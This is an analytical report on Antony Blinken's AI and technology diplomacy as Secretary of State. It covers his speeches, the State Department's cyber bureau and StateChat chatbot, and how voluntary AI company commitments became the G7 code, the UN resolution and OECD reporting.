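# Antony Blinken's AI diplomacy as U.S. Secretary of State, 2021–2025

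## What Blinken said about AI's benefits and dangers

Antony Blinken was U.S. Secretary of State from 26 January 2021 to 20 January 2025. He had advised President Joe Biden for nearly 20 years and, as Andrew Ross Sorkin of the *New York Times* noted in *Secretary Antony J. Blinken with Andrew Ross Sorkin* (2021), had served in three Democratic administrations. Blinken mostly spoke of AI as one of several emerging technologies until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, almost halfway through his term, after which he gave whole speeches about it.

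A Secretary of State has limited power over AI. The secretary represents the United States abroad, negotiates with other governments and decides how the State Department organises itself. Congress and the domestic agencies are responsible for regulating AI companies at home. The Commerce Department issues export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad (here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them), though the State Department has a say.

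Several offices shared responsibility for AI policy under Biden. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary, legally nonbinding safety commitments from leading AI companies, and Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the administration at Britain's Bletchley summit in November 2023, the first intergovernmental meeting on AI safety. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's department ran the export controls and housed the U.S. AI safety institute, which tests advanced AI systems and develops ways to evaluate them. Blinken's job was to win other governments' support for these policies. In his speeches he tended to say "we" when describing all of this work, which can make the State Department's share look larger than it was.

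### The "tech test"

On 13 July 2021 Blinken spoke at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and national defence. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also spoke there and linked technology to Biden's contest between democracy and autocracy. He said that making technology deliver was critical to making democracy deliver (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission*, 2021). Raimondo talked about China and allies, and said "We need to run faster," according to the South China Morning Post's *US and allies must set democratic rules*.

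Blinken said that democracies "have to pass the tech test together". Peterson (2021) quoted him at length in *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy*. Blinken argued that condemning "techno-authoritarianism" was not enough, and that the United States and its friends had to offer a rival model for governing AI and other new technologies. He expected to build this model piecemeal, through overlapping networks of countries, companies and universities, and pointed to agreements already under way with the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the "Quad" group (the United States, Japan, India and Australia). Jennifer Hansler of CNN reported that he singled out China and Russia.

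In the speech, Blinken worried mainly that the wrong governments would shape AI, and he said little about what AI itself might do wrong except in war. He wanted countries to reach a shared understanding of responsible military use, as they had for conventional and nuclear weapons, to prevent escalation and "unintended incidents". He raised that worry again at the United Nations three years later.

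### The 2023 article and the 2024 RSA speech

Two years later, the discussion had turned to generative AI. In *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, Blinken and Raimondo named GPT-4 in the second paragraph and compared AI with writing and the printing press. The *Financial Times* published the article on 24 July 2023 (law firm Akin Gump, *Secretaries Blinken and Raimondo Call for Multilateral Cooperation on Addressing AI*, 2023), within days of the White House's announcement of the voluntary commitments. Blinken and Raimondo wrote it mainly to tell foreign readers that the administration would take those pledges to the G7, the group of rich democracies, as the basis for an international code of conduct.

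They presented the commitments as a way to limit "near-term risks while fostering innovation". They also promised to work intensively with other governments on "longer-term AI risks and how to limit them", but did not say what those risks were.

Blinken gave the fullest account of his views on 6 May 2024 at the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity meeting in San Francisco. In *2024 RSA Conference Address*, Blinken (2024) listed AI among six "foundational" technologies, with microelectronics, quantum computing, biotechnology, telecommunications and clean energy. He said the six were converging and that each had to be understood as a "stack" running from hardware and software up to talent and rules. He added that a country that led in only one layer could still lose. That spring, the U.S. State Department (2024) made the same case in its own publications, describing innovation as a source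 of national power closer to geography or demography than to GDP.

He then set out five lines of technology diplomacy. The first was to spread the benefits of technology, with AI as his main example. The U.N. General Assembly had just adopted an American-drafted resolution on AI with more than 120 co-sponsors, and he wanted to use the same method for other technologies. The second was rules, where he listed the executive order, the company commitments, the G7's adoption of their core elements, the new AI safety institute and a declaration on military AI that 55 countries had endorsed. Most of the domestic items came from the White House or the Commerce Department.

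The third line was competition. Chinese firms had taken the lead in 5G mobile networks, and Blinken said this had taught the United States that it could not be complacent about the equipment that carries the world's information. The State Department would therefore help American and partner companies win contracts abroad for undersea cables, cloud computing and data storage. The fourth line, trusted supply chains, addressed dependence on a few places. Blinken said American factories made 10 per cent of the world's chips and China processed 80 per cent of critical minerals. Congress had put nearly $53 billion into the domestic chip industry, and a further $500 million fund was to help partners such as Mexico, Vietnam and the Philippines build up their own parts of the supply chain.

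The fifth line was protection, under a policy the administration called "small yard, high fence", which meant restricting few technologies but restricting those strictly. Blinken defended the controls on advanced chips as "carefully tailored". He said such chips were essential to frontier AI and future military power, and that the United States would not help rivals modernise their armed forces.

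The third and fifth lines are in tension with the first. A government that wants everyone to benefit from AI, wants its own and its partners' companies to win the contracts, and withholds the best chips from some countries has to decide case by case which aim to compromise, and Blinken did not offer a rule for doing so.

### The dangers he named

Blinken's list of dangers changed over time and probably with the audience. The table compares the 2023 article, the RSA speech and his address to the U.N. Security Council on 19 December 2024, a month before he left office.

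| Danger | July 2023 | May 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repression or surveillance | Yes | Yes, as a practice of rivals | Yes, against journalists and dissidents |
| Knowledge for making bioweapons | Yes | Only under synthetic biology | No |
| Cyberattacks that use AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lost jobs | No | Yes | No |
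| Autonomous or malfunctioning weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of human control over advanced AI | No | No | No |

In his RSA speech, Blinken talked to security professionals about ransomware and Chinese attacks on American infrastructure, but he did not link cyberattacks to AI. He also warned that cheap DNA synthesisers could help someone make a lethal pathogen. He treated this as a biotechnology problem, although he and Raimondo had named it as an AI risk ten months earlier.

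The December list is narrower, mostly because the UN Security Council deals with international peace, not lost jobs or biased algorithms. According to the Council's verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), Blinken told members that AI could make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace. He also made his earlier concern about unintended incidents more specific, saying that algorithms built into weapons might malfunction and "accidentally spark a conflict". He reported that Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had affirmed that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

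That is the closest he came to the danger in the table's last row. Researchers who worry about loss of control have in mind something broader than a faulty weapon, namely an advanced AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or switch off. Blinken did not mention this in the 2023 article or in his RSA, September 2024 or Security Council speeches. The phrase "longer-term AI risks" may have been meant to cover it, but could equally cover mass unemployment.

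Administration officials could use much stronger words about AI's dangers than Blinken did. Harris (2024), in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, said that governments must address the full range of risk, including "catastrophic risks to all of humanity", although she did not specify loss of control. At the Security Council that December, an invited expert had just assured members that future superintelligent systems would remain under human control when Blinken thanked him and moved on to misuse.

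More likely, Blinken thought of AI as an instrument. "Technology is amoral, not immoral. It depends how you use it," he told State Department staff in June 2024, according to Nextgov's *Blinken spotlights role of AI in diplomacy* (2024). He and Raimondo had written much the same in 2023, treating the use of AI as settled and asking how to use it. On that view, the dangers come from malicious use, careless use and the side effects of ordinary use, all of which diplomacy can address. The view does not easily account for a system with aims of its own.

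### The case for benefits, and the 80 per cent claim

Blinken argued that AI could help the world meet the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims such as ending hunger and widening access to education that U.N. members had agreed to reach by 2030. He said at a U.N. side event in September 2023 that the world was on track to meet just 12 per cent of them. The Guardian Nigeria's *United States decries downturn in SDGs performance, advocates AI* quoted his conclusion that governments had to use every tool they had, including AI.

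A year later, in *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development*, Blinken (2024) described chatbots tutoring students with disabilities in Brazil, AI balancing renewable power grids in Indonesia and apps helping Indian farmers adapt to a changing climate. He conceded that the AI revolution was "leaving people behind" because they lacked access and skills, and argued that helping them was also in America's interest because disease and climate change cross borders.

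Blinken made his boldest claim at RSA, where he said studies suggested that AI could accelerate progress on "a full 80 percent of these goals". At the Security Council he said "nearly 80 per cent". He did not name the studies on either occasion. The figure matches one in *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), by Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, which is very probably its source, directly or at second hand.

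Blinken's wording implies more than Vinuesa and colleagues measured. For each of the 169 targets that make up the 17 goals, the researchers, who came from engineering and the natural and social sciences, searched the literature for evidence that AI could help or hinder it. One published study was enough to count, though they found several for nearly all targets. They discussed each case until they agreed. They found evidence that AI could help with 134 targets (79 per cent) and hinder 59 (35 per cent). A target could be on both lists. For instance, analysing satellite images with AI can help locate poverty, but AI may also raise the qualifications that jobs demand and so widen inequality.

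Blinken spoke of goals, but the 79 per cent is the share of targets that AI might help to meet. The figure does not measure how much AI would help, how soon or at what cost. Blinken also did not mention the 35 per cent.

The researchers tested how much weak evidence had inflated their totals. They weighted each reference from 1, for rigorous work that could be generalised, down to 0.25, for pure speculation, and used only the strongest reference on each side of each target. The share of targets AI could help fell from 79 to 71 per cent, and the share it could harm fell from 35 to 23 per cent. These results seem to support Blinken's case, but Vinuesa and colleagues gave reasons for caution that weighting could not remove. Researchers and companies prefer to publish good news, harms may take longer to appear, and many of the hopeful results came from laboratories, small datasets or prototypes.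 They also found only a handful of examples from countries without strong AI research, which are often the countries the goals are meant to help most.

The paper was published in January 2020, before the generative systems that Blinken was promoting in 2024 existed in anything like that form. It defined AI broadly enough to include weather forecasting and medical diagnosis software. There was decent support for Blinken's underlying point that AI had uses across most areas of development, but almost none for the number as a forecast of progress.

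### Digital solidarity and its critics

Blinken also used the RSA speech to launch the U.S. State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*. Both the speech and the strategy centered on "digital solidarity". In *A New Future for Digital Solidarity*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Julia Brock quoted the official definition of the phrase as a willingness to work together on shared goals, stand together, and help partners build capacity. American aid to Costa Rica and Albania after severe cyberattacks served as the model.

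The department contrasted digital solidarity with "digital sovereignty", the idea that each country should control its own data, networks and suppliers. China and Russia practise a version that includes censorship, while the European Union practises a milder one, chiefly through data protection law. Pablo Chavez, a technology policy expert, had proposed digital solidarity as the alternative in a 2022 article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He argued that open societies could get the independence they wanted by pooling their strengths, without isolating themselves.

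Sceptics suspected that the strategy was American industrial policy under a friendlier name. CyberScoop's *State Department wants ‘digital solidarity’ at center of tech diplomacy* pointed out that the open internet Washington was defending had long run on American companies' products, and many governments wanted more control for that reason. The outlet judged that the strategy mostly restated existing policy and was easiest to understand as a plan to counter Beijing. The strategy also opposed a European proposal to let telecom operators charge a "fair share" to the mostly American streaming and cloud companies whose traffic fills their networks. CEPA's *Washington Wakes Up to Europe’s Fair Share Danger* backed the administration's priorities but warned it against building digital barriers of its own. The warning came soon after Congress passed a law to force the Chinese company ByteDance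 to sell TikTok.

The most developed criticism came from the think tank New America. In *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Fang and Hwang (2024) compared Blinken's doctrine with the "freedom to connect" that Hillary Clinton had championed as Secretary of State in 2010. They argued that Clinton's campaign had turned free speech into a matter of market access for Silicon Valley, and that it lost credibility after the revelation of mass surveillance by the U.S. National Security Agency. They thought Blinken was repeating the mistake by assuming that democracies make technology that respects rights and autocracies make harmful technology. American firms such as Palantir and Clearview AI sell surveillance tools to police forces at home. If Washington punished Chinese companies for such products but treated the American ones as a competitive strength, other countries would notice the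 double standard. Fang and Hwang proposed judging technology by what it does, regardless of who makes it, and working with China on common AI standards.

At the RSA Conference, Blinken said the United States would work with any country or company that shared its vision, "not just American firms". Adam Segal, who had advised the State Department's cyber bureau, said solidarity extended beyond formal allies to any government that prioritized rights-respecting technology. Nathaniel Fick, the department's top cyber diplomat, told reporters that countries deserved "a compelling choice" and that TikTok was a unique security case that set no precedent.

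That answer is partly convincing for cables and chips. Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Taiwan were partners in the Pacific cable that Blinken described, and the money for chip supply chains was meant to build industry in other countries. The answer is less convincing for AI. In September 2024 Blinken announced a partnership to bring AI models, computing credits and training to poorer countries. All eight companies in it were American, and he told the audience that wider access was also "in the interests of our firms". Few companies outside the United States and China could have supplied comparable models at the time, so the choice of partners is not evidence of bad faith. But a government in Africa or South-East Asia that took up the offer would still have depended on American technology, which is what advocates of digital sovereignty object to.

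## How Blinken reorganised the State Department for technology

Blinken's technology diplomacy needed officials who understood technology, but he thought the State Department had too few of them and did not count himself as one. In *A Conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI) at State*, a talk to staff on 28 June 2024, he recalled serving on a White House committee of deputies during the Obama administration. Almost every problem the committee discussed had a partly technical answer, but most people who work in foreign policy have no scientific training. He said he came to need "scientists and technologists at the table" even to tell him whether a problem required their expertise.

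The joke describes a real difficulty, because a diplomat who does not recognise a question as technical will not call an expert. Ordinary officers therefore need some technical knowledge of their own as well as specialist offices to consult, and Blinken's reforms tried to provide both.

### The 2021 modernization agenda

Blinken announced his modernization agenda, a programme to reorganise the department and update its skills and tools, on 27 October 2021 at the Foreign Service Institute, where American diplomats train. As Blinken (2021) put it in *Antony Blinken Speech on Modernizing American Democracy Transcript*, the plan had five pillars:

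1. Build expertise in climate, global health, cybersecurity and emerging technologies, economics, and multilateral diplomacy.
2. Encourage new ideas and internal dissent.
3. Recruit and keep a more diverse workforce.
4. Modernise the department's technology, communications and analysis.
5. Revive face-to-face diplomacy, which security rules had made difficult.

The pillars on expertise and technology later shaped the department's work on AI, although Blinken did not mention AI in the speech, which he gave a year before ChatGPT was released. To build expertise, he said he would create a cyber bureau and appoint a technology envoy. To improve the department's technology, he asked for 50 per cent more money for IT. He also pointed to the department's first data strategy, published the month before, and admitted that staff could not get the department's data in a timely or useful way.

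Blinken returned to the institute on 30 October 2024 to report on progress. In *American Diplomacy for a New Era* (2024), he listed the new offices, a wave of data officer hires and an online passport renewal service that more than a million people had used. He did not say how much of the extra technology money Congress had granted. Three years into the programme, he still wanted to close the gap between the skills the department had and those it would need, and to make it easier for outside experts to join for short periods.

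### The cyber bureau and the technology envoy

In 2019, under President Donald Trump, the State Department told Congress that it planned a bureau for cyberspace security and the security side of emerging technologies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not consulted other agencies about the plan or shown that data and evidence supported its design. *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that the department corrected both problems under Blinken. The department also gave the bureau a wider mission that included economic opportunity and American values as well as security.

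The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy opened in April 2022, and Nathaniel Fick led it as ambassador-at-large until January 2025. According to GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), much of the bureau came from an existing office that coordinated cyber issues and a communications policy division in the department's economic wing. GAO counted 37 people working on cyberspace security, which included negotiating norms of state behaviour and coordinating with other governments. Another 37 worked on communications policy, including the security of 5G networks, and six worked on digital freedom, meaning privacy and human rights online. Six was a small team for a government that had promised rights-respecting technology, though the department's human rights bureau also worked on internet freedom. The new bureau grew from $18 million and 92 positions at its start to about $24 million and 108 positions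 by 2024.

The technology envoy's office opened on 3 January 2023. It had a narrower remit than the bureau and more direct responsibility for AI. It developed strategy on AI, biotechnology and quantum technology and coordinated the department's work on them. Seth Center ran the office and was acting envoy when he took part in talks on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

Accounts differ on whom the envoy reported to. In 2021 Blinken said that both new leaders would report to Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman for at least the first year. In January 2024 GAO described the envoy as reporting to the deputy secretary through Fick, but in April 2025 Love-Grayer testified that the envoy reported directly to the Secretary while the bureau reported to the deputy. The department may have changed the arrangement, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

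The duties of the cyber bureau and the envoy also overlapped. Bureau officials told GAO that this happened where AI policy met broader internet governance. They said the bureau handled overarching digital topics and partnerships, while the envoy used international partnerships to advance work on emerging technology. Under this division, either office could have claimed an international agreement on AI, which is both a digital partnership and a partnership on emerging technology.

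GAO found that the bureau, by bringing cyber work under one ambassador, had put the department in a better position to meet its goals. It also found that the department had followed all eight of the good reform practices it checked, such as naming a leader and planning for staff. Officials said that an ambassador could meet more senior foreign officials and that the bureau cut through bureaucracy. Fick told the auditors that a session on cyber issues at the 2023 conference of American ambassadors was full.

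This is decent evidence that the department managed the change well and that its diplomats took cyber issues more seriously, but weak evidence about diplomatic results. Most of the examples came from officials who had a stake in the bureau, and the eight practices concern how an agency reorganises, not what it then achieves. Love-Grayer said that GAO had not assessed progress towards the department's 2024 cyber and digital strategy, and that it was too early to tell whether the bureau's efforts were producing measurable results.

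GAO also reported that roles were still unclear and that the department still lacked skilled staff. Fick acknowledged that the department would struggle to compete with private companies for people, and he responded partly by training existing diplomats. The Foreign Service Institute began a course for cyber and digital officers, and the department made fluency in cyber topics a criterion for choosing ambassadors. Fick wanted a trained officer in every embassy by the end of 2024.

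It is unclear whether Blinken achieved his goal of having a trained officer in every embassy. A bureau official told GAO that more than 250 officers had completed training between 2023 and March 2025. That would probably have been enough for one in each embassy if the department had spread them evenly. But the figure doesn't show how many embassies had one, and diplomats change posts every few years.

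### AI tools for diplomats

The department adopted generative AI while the two offices were negotiating about it abroad. In autumn 2023 it released an Enterprise AI Strategy, which Blinken described as a roadmap for using AI to advance foreign policy and strengthen the institution. He justified the effort to staff by saying that AI could take over routine work, leaving diplomats more time to meet people, and could improve analysis by finding connections that people missed.

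The department produced a lot of routine text, including an average of 6,300 diplomatic cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*. The fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government, helped finance StateChat, an internal chatbot that can handle sensitive but unclassified information. Department staff were testing it in June 2024.

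A second tool, Northstar, monitors the media. Blinken said it took in about a million articles a day from some 200 countries in more than 100 languages, then translated and summarised them for embassy press officers. He also launched AI.State, an internal website with training videos, the department's AI tools and a library of prompts that colleagues had found useful. Matthew Graviss, the chief data and AI officer, said his team studied tens of thousands of StateChat prompts to learn what the most skilled users did and turn it into training for everyone else.

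Blinken's favourite example was an officer who takes over the energy portfolio at an embassy and inherits 30 or more cables from a predecessor. The new officer needs to know what the host government wants from the United States, what it wants from other countries and which people matter. Blinken said that reading the cables and compiling notes would take days or perhaps weeks. In a demonstration in his office the day before, one or two prompts had produced a coherent briefing in about five seconds.

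The example is a good one because embassies lose knowledge whenever staff rotate. The demonstration showed that the summary could be produced quickly, but not that it was accurate. Blinken praised the summary as coherent, but a coherent summary can still misstate a minister's position or leave out the most important cable, and a newcomer who has not read the cables would struggle to notice. Graviss added that the predecessor must have left the documents in some order. The fair comparison is probably between reading 30 cables unaided and reading a summary followed by the most important cables, which would still save a good deal of time.

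Blinken named two main risks in using AI at work. The tools might give attackers a way into the department's systems, and they might entrench bias in how diplomats approach issues. He also mentioned that hostile countries and groups could use AI as a weapon. He did not mention invented or mistaken answers, the most obvious risk in the cable example. He thought that if the department planned for the dangers, the benefits would far outweigh them.

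In the full transcript, Blinken also qualified his remark that technology is amoral. He said this was true "for the most part" and added that "we'll see AI may be different", but did not explain how.

### The hours saved

In October 2024 Blinken said that the department's AI tools had saved staff "tens of thousands of hours" in a few months on tasks including translating documents, checking facts in reports and following the news. He did not say how the department had calculated the figure. GAO's reviews of the cyber bureau do not help verify it because they covered cyber diplomacy, not the chatbot.

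Later figures make Blinken's claim plausible. MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* reports that StateChat had more than 62,000 users by June 2026 and that staff at 98 per cent of American diplomatic posts had adopted it. The Technology Modernization Fund says that users report saving an average of two hours a week, that the most common uses save 20,000 hours a week in total, and that the tool should save nearly 2 million hours in 2026. Blinken's claim required much smaller savings, since 10,000 employees each saving one hour a month would have reached 30,000 hours in three months.

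The later figures are harder to reconcile. Two hours a week for 62,000 people would be 124,000 hours, six times the fund's weekly total of 20,000. That total is about 20 minutes per user, or roughly 1 million hours a year, half the projection for 2026. The weekly total leaves out less common uses, which may explain some of the difference, and the two-hour average may describe regular users, not everyone who has logged in. But people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken, and they may not count the time they or their colleagues spend correcting the output. The figures are good evidence that many diplomats find StateChat useful, but much weaker evidence of how many hours it saves.

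### After January 2025

Fick left in January 2025, when Trump returned to office, and Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat, became the bureau's acting head. On 22 April Blinken's successor, Marco Rubio, announced a reorganisation that moved the bureau from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for economic growth. Rubio called the department "bloated, bureaucratic, and unable to perform its essential diplomatic mission", Weber (2025) reported in *Rubio downgrades cyber-AI office in major State Dept. reorganization*. He also planned to cut US-based staff by 15 per cent, according to Kimball (2025) in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*.

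A district court blocked the layoffs, but the Supreme Court allowed them, and on 11 July the department dismissed nine to 11 people from the cyber bureau. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they included five of the eight staff who worked on relations with countries and regions. The department also removed Bachus and began to divide the bureau. The cyberspace security team went to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. The digital freedom office effectively closed, and many of its staff moved to public diplomacy. The communications policy team and the managers of foreign cyber aid stayed. All five civil servants in the technology envoy's office lost their jobs, though some Foreign Service officers remained.

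A department spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that many of the offices marked for closure had outlived their purpose, strayed from it or duplicated other work. Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the changes "short-sighted and illogical". He argued that cyber and digital issues depend on each other, so separate chains of command would lead to turf wars.

The complaint about duplication had some basis, since the bureau's officials had told GAO that their work overlapped with the envoy's. Dismissing most or all of the envoy's specialists may have reduced that overlap, but the department also lost expertise in AI. Dividing the bureau is harder to defend on the same grounds, because GAO had attributed the bureau's success to bringing scattered teams together, and the reorganisation separated them again. The communications policy team returned to the economic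 wing, where its predecessor had worked before 2022.

The department still worked on AI under Rubio. Its Bureau of Emerging Threats formally opened nearly a year after he announced it, with orders to counter cyberattacks and the use of AI and other advanced technology as weapons, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. Blinken's envoy had a broader job, which included building partnerships around the technology.

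Fick's post stayed empty until 7 August 2026, when the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm a package of more than 70 nominees that included Adam Cassady, a telecommunications official. Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, wrote that it was unclear how much influence he would have over what remained of the bureau.

StateChat fared much better, and in July 2026 the department published a guide for other agencies with the chatbot as its case study. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) notes that the guide allows two to three years for data and AI strategy before development starts. On that timetable, the groundwork for StateChat, which was released in 2024, would date from Blinken's first years in office. Kelly Fletcher, the chief information officer, worked on the modernization agenda under Blinken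 and co-signed the guide's introduction under Rubio.

The new administration changed the model behind the department's chatbot, StateChat, which had run on Anthropic's Claude until Trump directed agencies to cancel their Anthropic contracts. The department switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which moved the cutoff for the chatbot's built-in knowledge from June 2025 back to May 2024, according to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. The earlier cutoff matters little when an officer asks for a summary of cables, because the cables supply the facts, but it matters more when the officer asks about recent events without supplying documents.

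In October 2026 the department told staff to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that the order followed Trump's change of terminology and exempted legal language and historical records.

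## How company pledges became international principles

On 31 May 2023, Blinken attended a meeting in Luleå, Sweden, of the EU–U.S. Trade and Technology Council, where American and European officials co-ordinate policy. The day before, hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, promised a draft voluntary code of conduct for AI within weeks. Blinken said the council could help establish codes "open to all like-minded countries", according to Fox News.

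Vestager also explained why a law would not be enough. The EU expected political agreement on its AI Act by the end of the year, but the rules would take another two or three years to come into force "in the best possible case", and the technology was changing "by the month".

The G7 had opened its own talks on generative AI at its summit in Japan that same month. These talks, called the Hiroshima AI Process, eventually produced the international code. Over the next ten months, the Biden administration obtained pledges from American companies, negotiated a G7 code based on them, and then sought the endorsement of the whole United Nations. Blinken described the sequence in much the same way in September 2024.

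It made sense to start with the companies, then go to the G7 and then the UN. The White House could reach an agreement with a few companies without waiting for Congress, and most other developers of advanced AI were based in G7 countries. The UN could add the approval of governments that had not taken part in the first two rounds.

### From seven companies to the G7

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House set out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). They would also reward outsiders who found flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish their models' abilities and limits. The last two commitments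 were to research risks to society and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments that concerned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore exempted the models people were using that summer. The wording left it unclear which later models they covered. If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments would soon cover most large new models, but if the frontier moved with each release, a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals would never have to test its models.

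The Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of the pledges called for outside oversight but did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The White House described the pledges as only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered the same issues.

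Blinken and Raimondo wrote three days later that they would "expand and internationalise" the commitments through the G7. They largely succeeded. On 30 October the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed a code of conduct and called on developers to commit to it. The code plainly drew on the American text. Under both documents, developers are to examine whether a model could help someone find and exploit software flaws, and both include the caveat that such abilities "could also have useful defensive applications". Inflection, one of the seven companies, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the July commitments and would make them operate globally.

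The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains 11 actions. Developers should:

1. Test for risks and reduce them throughout development.
2. Watch for flaws and misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do.
4. Share information about risks and incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose risk-management policies.
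6. Secure their models and facilities.
7. Help users identify AI-generated content.
8. Research safety and social risks.
9. Build systems that address global problems.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property.

Most of these have a counterpart in the July commitments. The clearest additions are the separate actions on risk-management policies, on technical standards, and on personal data and intellectual property.

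### The UN resolution

The United States submitted its draft UN resolution on 11 March 2024 with 54 other countries as sponsors. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote ten days later, as resolution 78/265. By then more than 120 other member states had co-sponsored it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports that the American representative said her country had engaged with over 120 countries on the text. China obtained its own resolution, 78/311, that summer.

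Much of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) concerns economic development. The Assembly resolved to narrow the digital divide and called for funding, training and technical help for poorer countries, along with technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". The safety measures taken from the earlier texts appear mostly in one paragraph with 17 sub-items. This balance probably helps explain the long list of sponsors, since a resolution about testing frontier models would have offered little to countries that had none.

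### One provision in three texts

The fate of a single promise, to test AI systems for dangers before releasing them, shows what the wider agreement cost.

| | Company commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | UN resolution, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Companies that signed | Any organisation developing advanced AI | Member states and, "where applicable", others |
| Systems covered | New generative models beyond the frontier | "The most advanced AI systems" | All non-military AI |
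| Timing | For major public releases | Throughout development, particularly before release | During design and before deployment |
| Outside testers | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Dangers to test for | Five areas | Seven areas | Not specified |
| Publishing test results | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

The G7 mostly strengthened the substance of the companies' pledges. The companies had promised "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system do harm, to check for risks involving biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, self-replication, and bias. The G7 added nuclear weapons, disinformation, and accidents that set off a chain reaction across a city or an industry. It also called for testing systems at several points in their life, especially before they reached the market.

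But the G7 loosened the obligation. The companies had committed to a testing regime for all major releases within scope. Under the code, developers "should" take "appropriate" measures in proportion to the risk, and each jurisdiction may apply the actions in its own way.

The UN General Assembly kept only the timing of the earlier promise unchanged. It encouraged member states, in line with their own priorities, to promote "effective measures" for testing and reducing risks before deployment. It left out red-teaming, independent testers and the list of dangers, and asked that the measures also promote innovation. Almost any government with a policy on AI testing could say that it complied. Each step extended the promise to more countries or more kinds of AI, but the final version required no specific action.

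### Who checks the G7 code

The G7 put off the question of monitoring when it published the code. Its ministers returned to the question in Trento, Italy, in March 2024 and asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, for help. The OECD designed a 39-question survey, tested it that summer and launched it in February 2025, a few weeks after Blinken left office.

Companies fill in the questionnaire once a year and the OECD publishes their answers. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not "assess or verify the substance". The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for acting contrary to its own report, but an employee, a journalist or a rival would probably have to expose the discrepancy first.

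The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 by late November 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. So did Fayston Preparatory School in Korea, although the G7 leaders had a different kind of developer in mind. None of the reports came from a Chinese company. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report when the OECD (2026) launched a simpler second version in May. The French developer Mistral AI and Japan's SoftBank were among them, but neither had published a 2026 report by the end of November, with the OECD's deadline for its next analysis still to come in January.

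*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026) draws on the first 24 reports, a survey of 110 people in the AI field and interviews with some of those involved. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues found that reporting had helped companies assign responsibilities and find gaps in their own policies, but was much less useful to outsiders. The reports ran from nine to 60 pages, and most did not clearly separate what a company was already doing from what it planned to do. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, so readers usually could not tell how the models had performed.

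Bogen and colleagues recommended more measurable answers and a clear statement of which parts an independent auditor had checked. They also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the questionnaire had completed it.

The second version partly addresses the problem of comparison. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, for instance, reports that 26 of 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of those 26 report specific methods for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model itself. These figures are useful, but they are still based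 on what organisations report about themselves.

The G7's digital ministers were still discussing the safety of frontier AI on 20 October 2026, and the chair raised the option of a high-level expert group in a statement, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

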